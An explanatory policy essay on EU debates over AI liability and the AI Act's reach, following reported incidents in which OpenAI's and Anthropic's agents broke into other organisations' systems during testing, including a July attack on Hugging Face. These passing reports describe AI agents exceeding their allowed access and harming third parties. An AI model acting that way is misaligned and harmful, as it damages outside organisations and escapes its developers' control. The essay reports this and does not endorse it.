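On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to require information from companies that make general-purpose AI models and to fine them, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, who spoke to Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* About three weeks later, the European Commission began asking developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about their safety practices. The Commission is also looking into the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems during testing.

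The AI Act has limits here. It largely excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it may not cover OpenAI's research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. The Commission's scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, says the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Even if she is right, Hugging Face would not receive the money from a fine.

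On 22 October the European Parliament debated whether to revive the AI liability rules the Commission had withdrawn the year before. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the question divided the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

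Her charger example fits the self-driving car better than the July attack, because somebody bought the charger. Hugging Face never bought OpenAI's research model and was more like the neighbour of a factory that blew up. Her proposal to cover testing is therefore the more important part of her argument. Bringing back the withdrawn directive would do less, since claimants would still have to prove fault.

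Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which have not yet taken effect. She said the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". The Act mainly sets rules for how companies should prevent harm, whereas her opponents were asking who pays when companies fail to prevent it. Still, it is reasonable to want to see how existing rules work before adding more, and Kokalari's position would be stronger if national courts handled compensation claims well under ordinary law. A case like Hugging Face's could test that.

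After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc summarises. If the framework depends on what a model can do, rather than whether anyone has sold it, it could cover the unreleased research model that product liability law misses. It would also exclude most smaller developers, at least until their models gain this ability. But a company might not know that its model could carry out such attacks until it had run the kind of test that went wrong in July, so the framework would have to cover that test as well.
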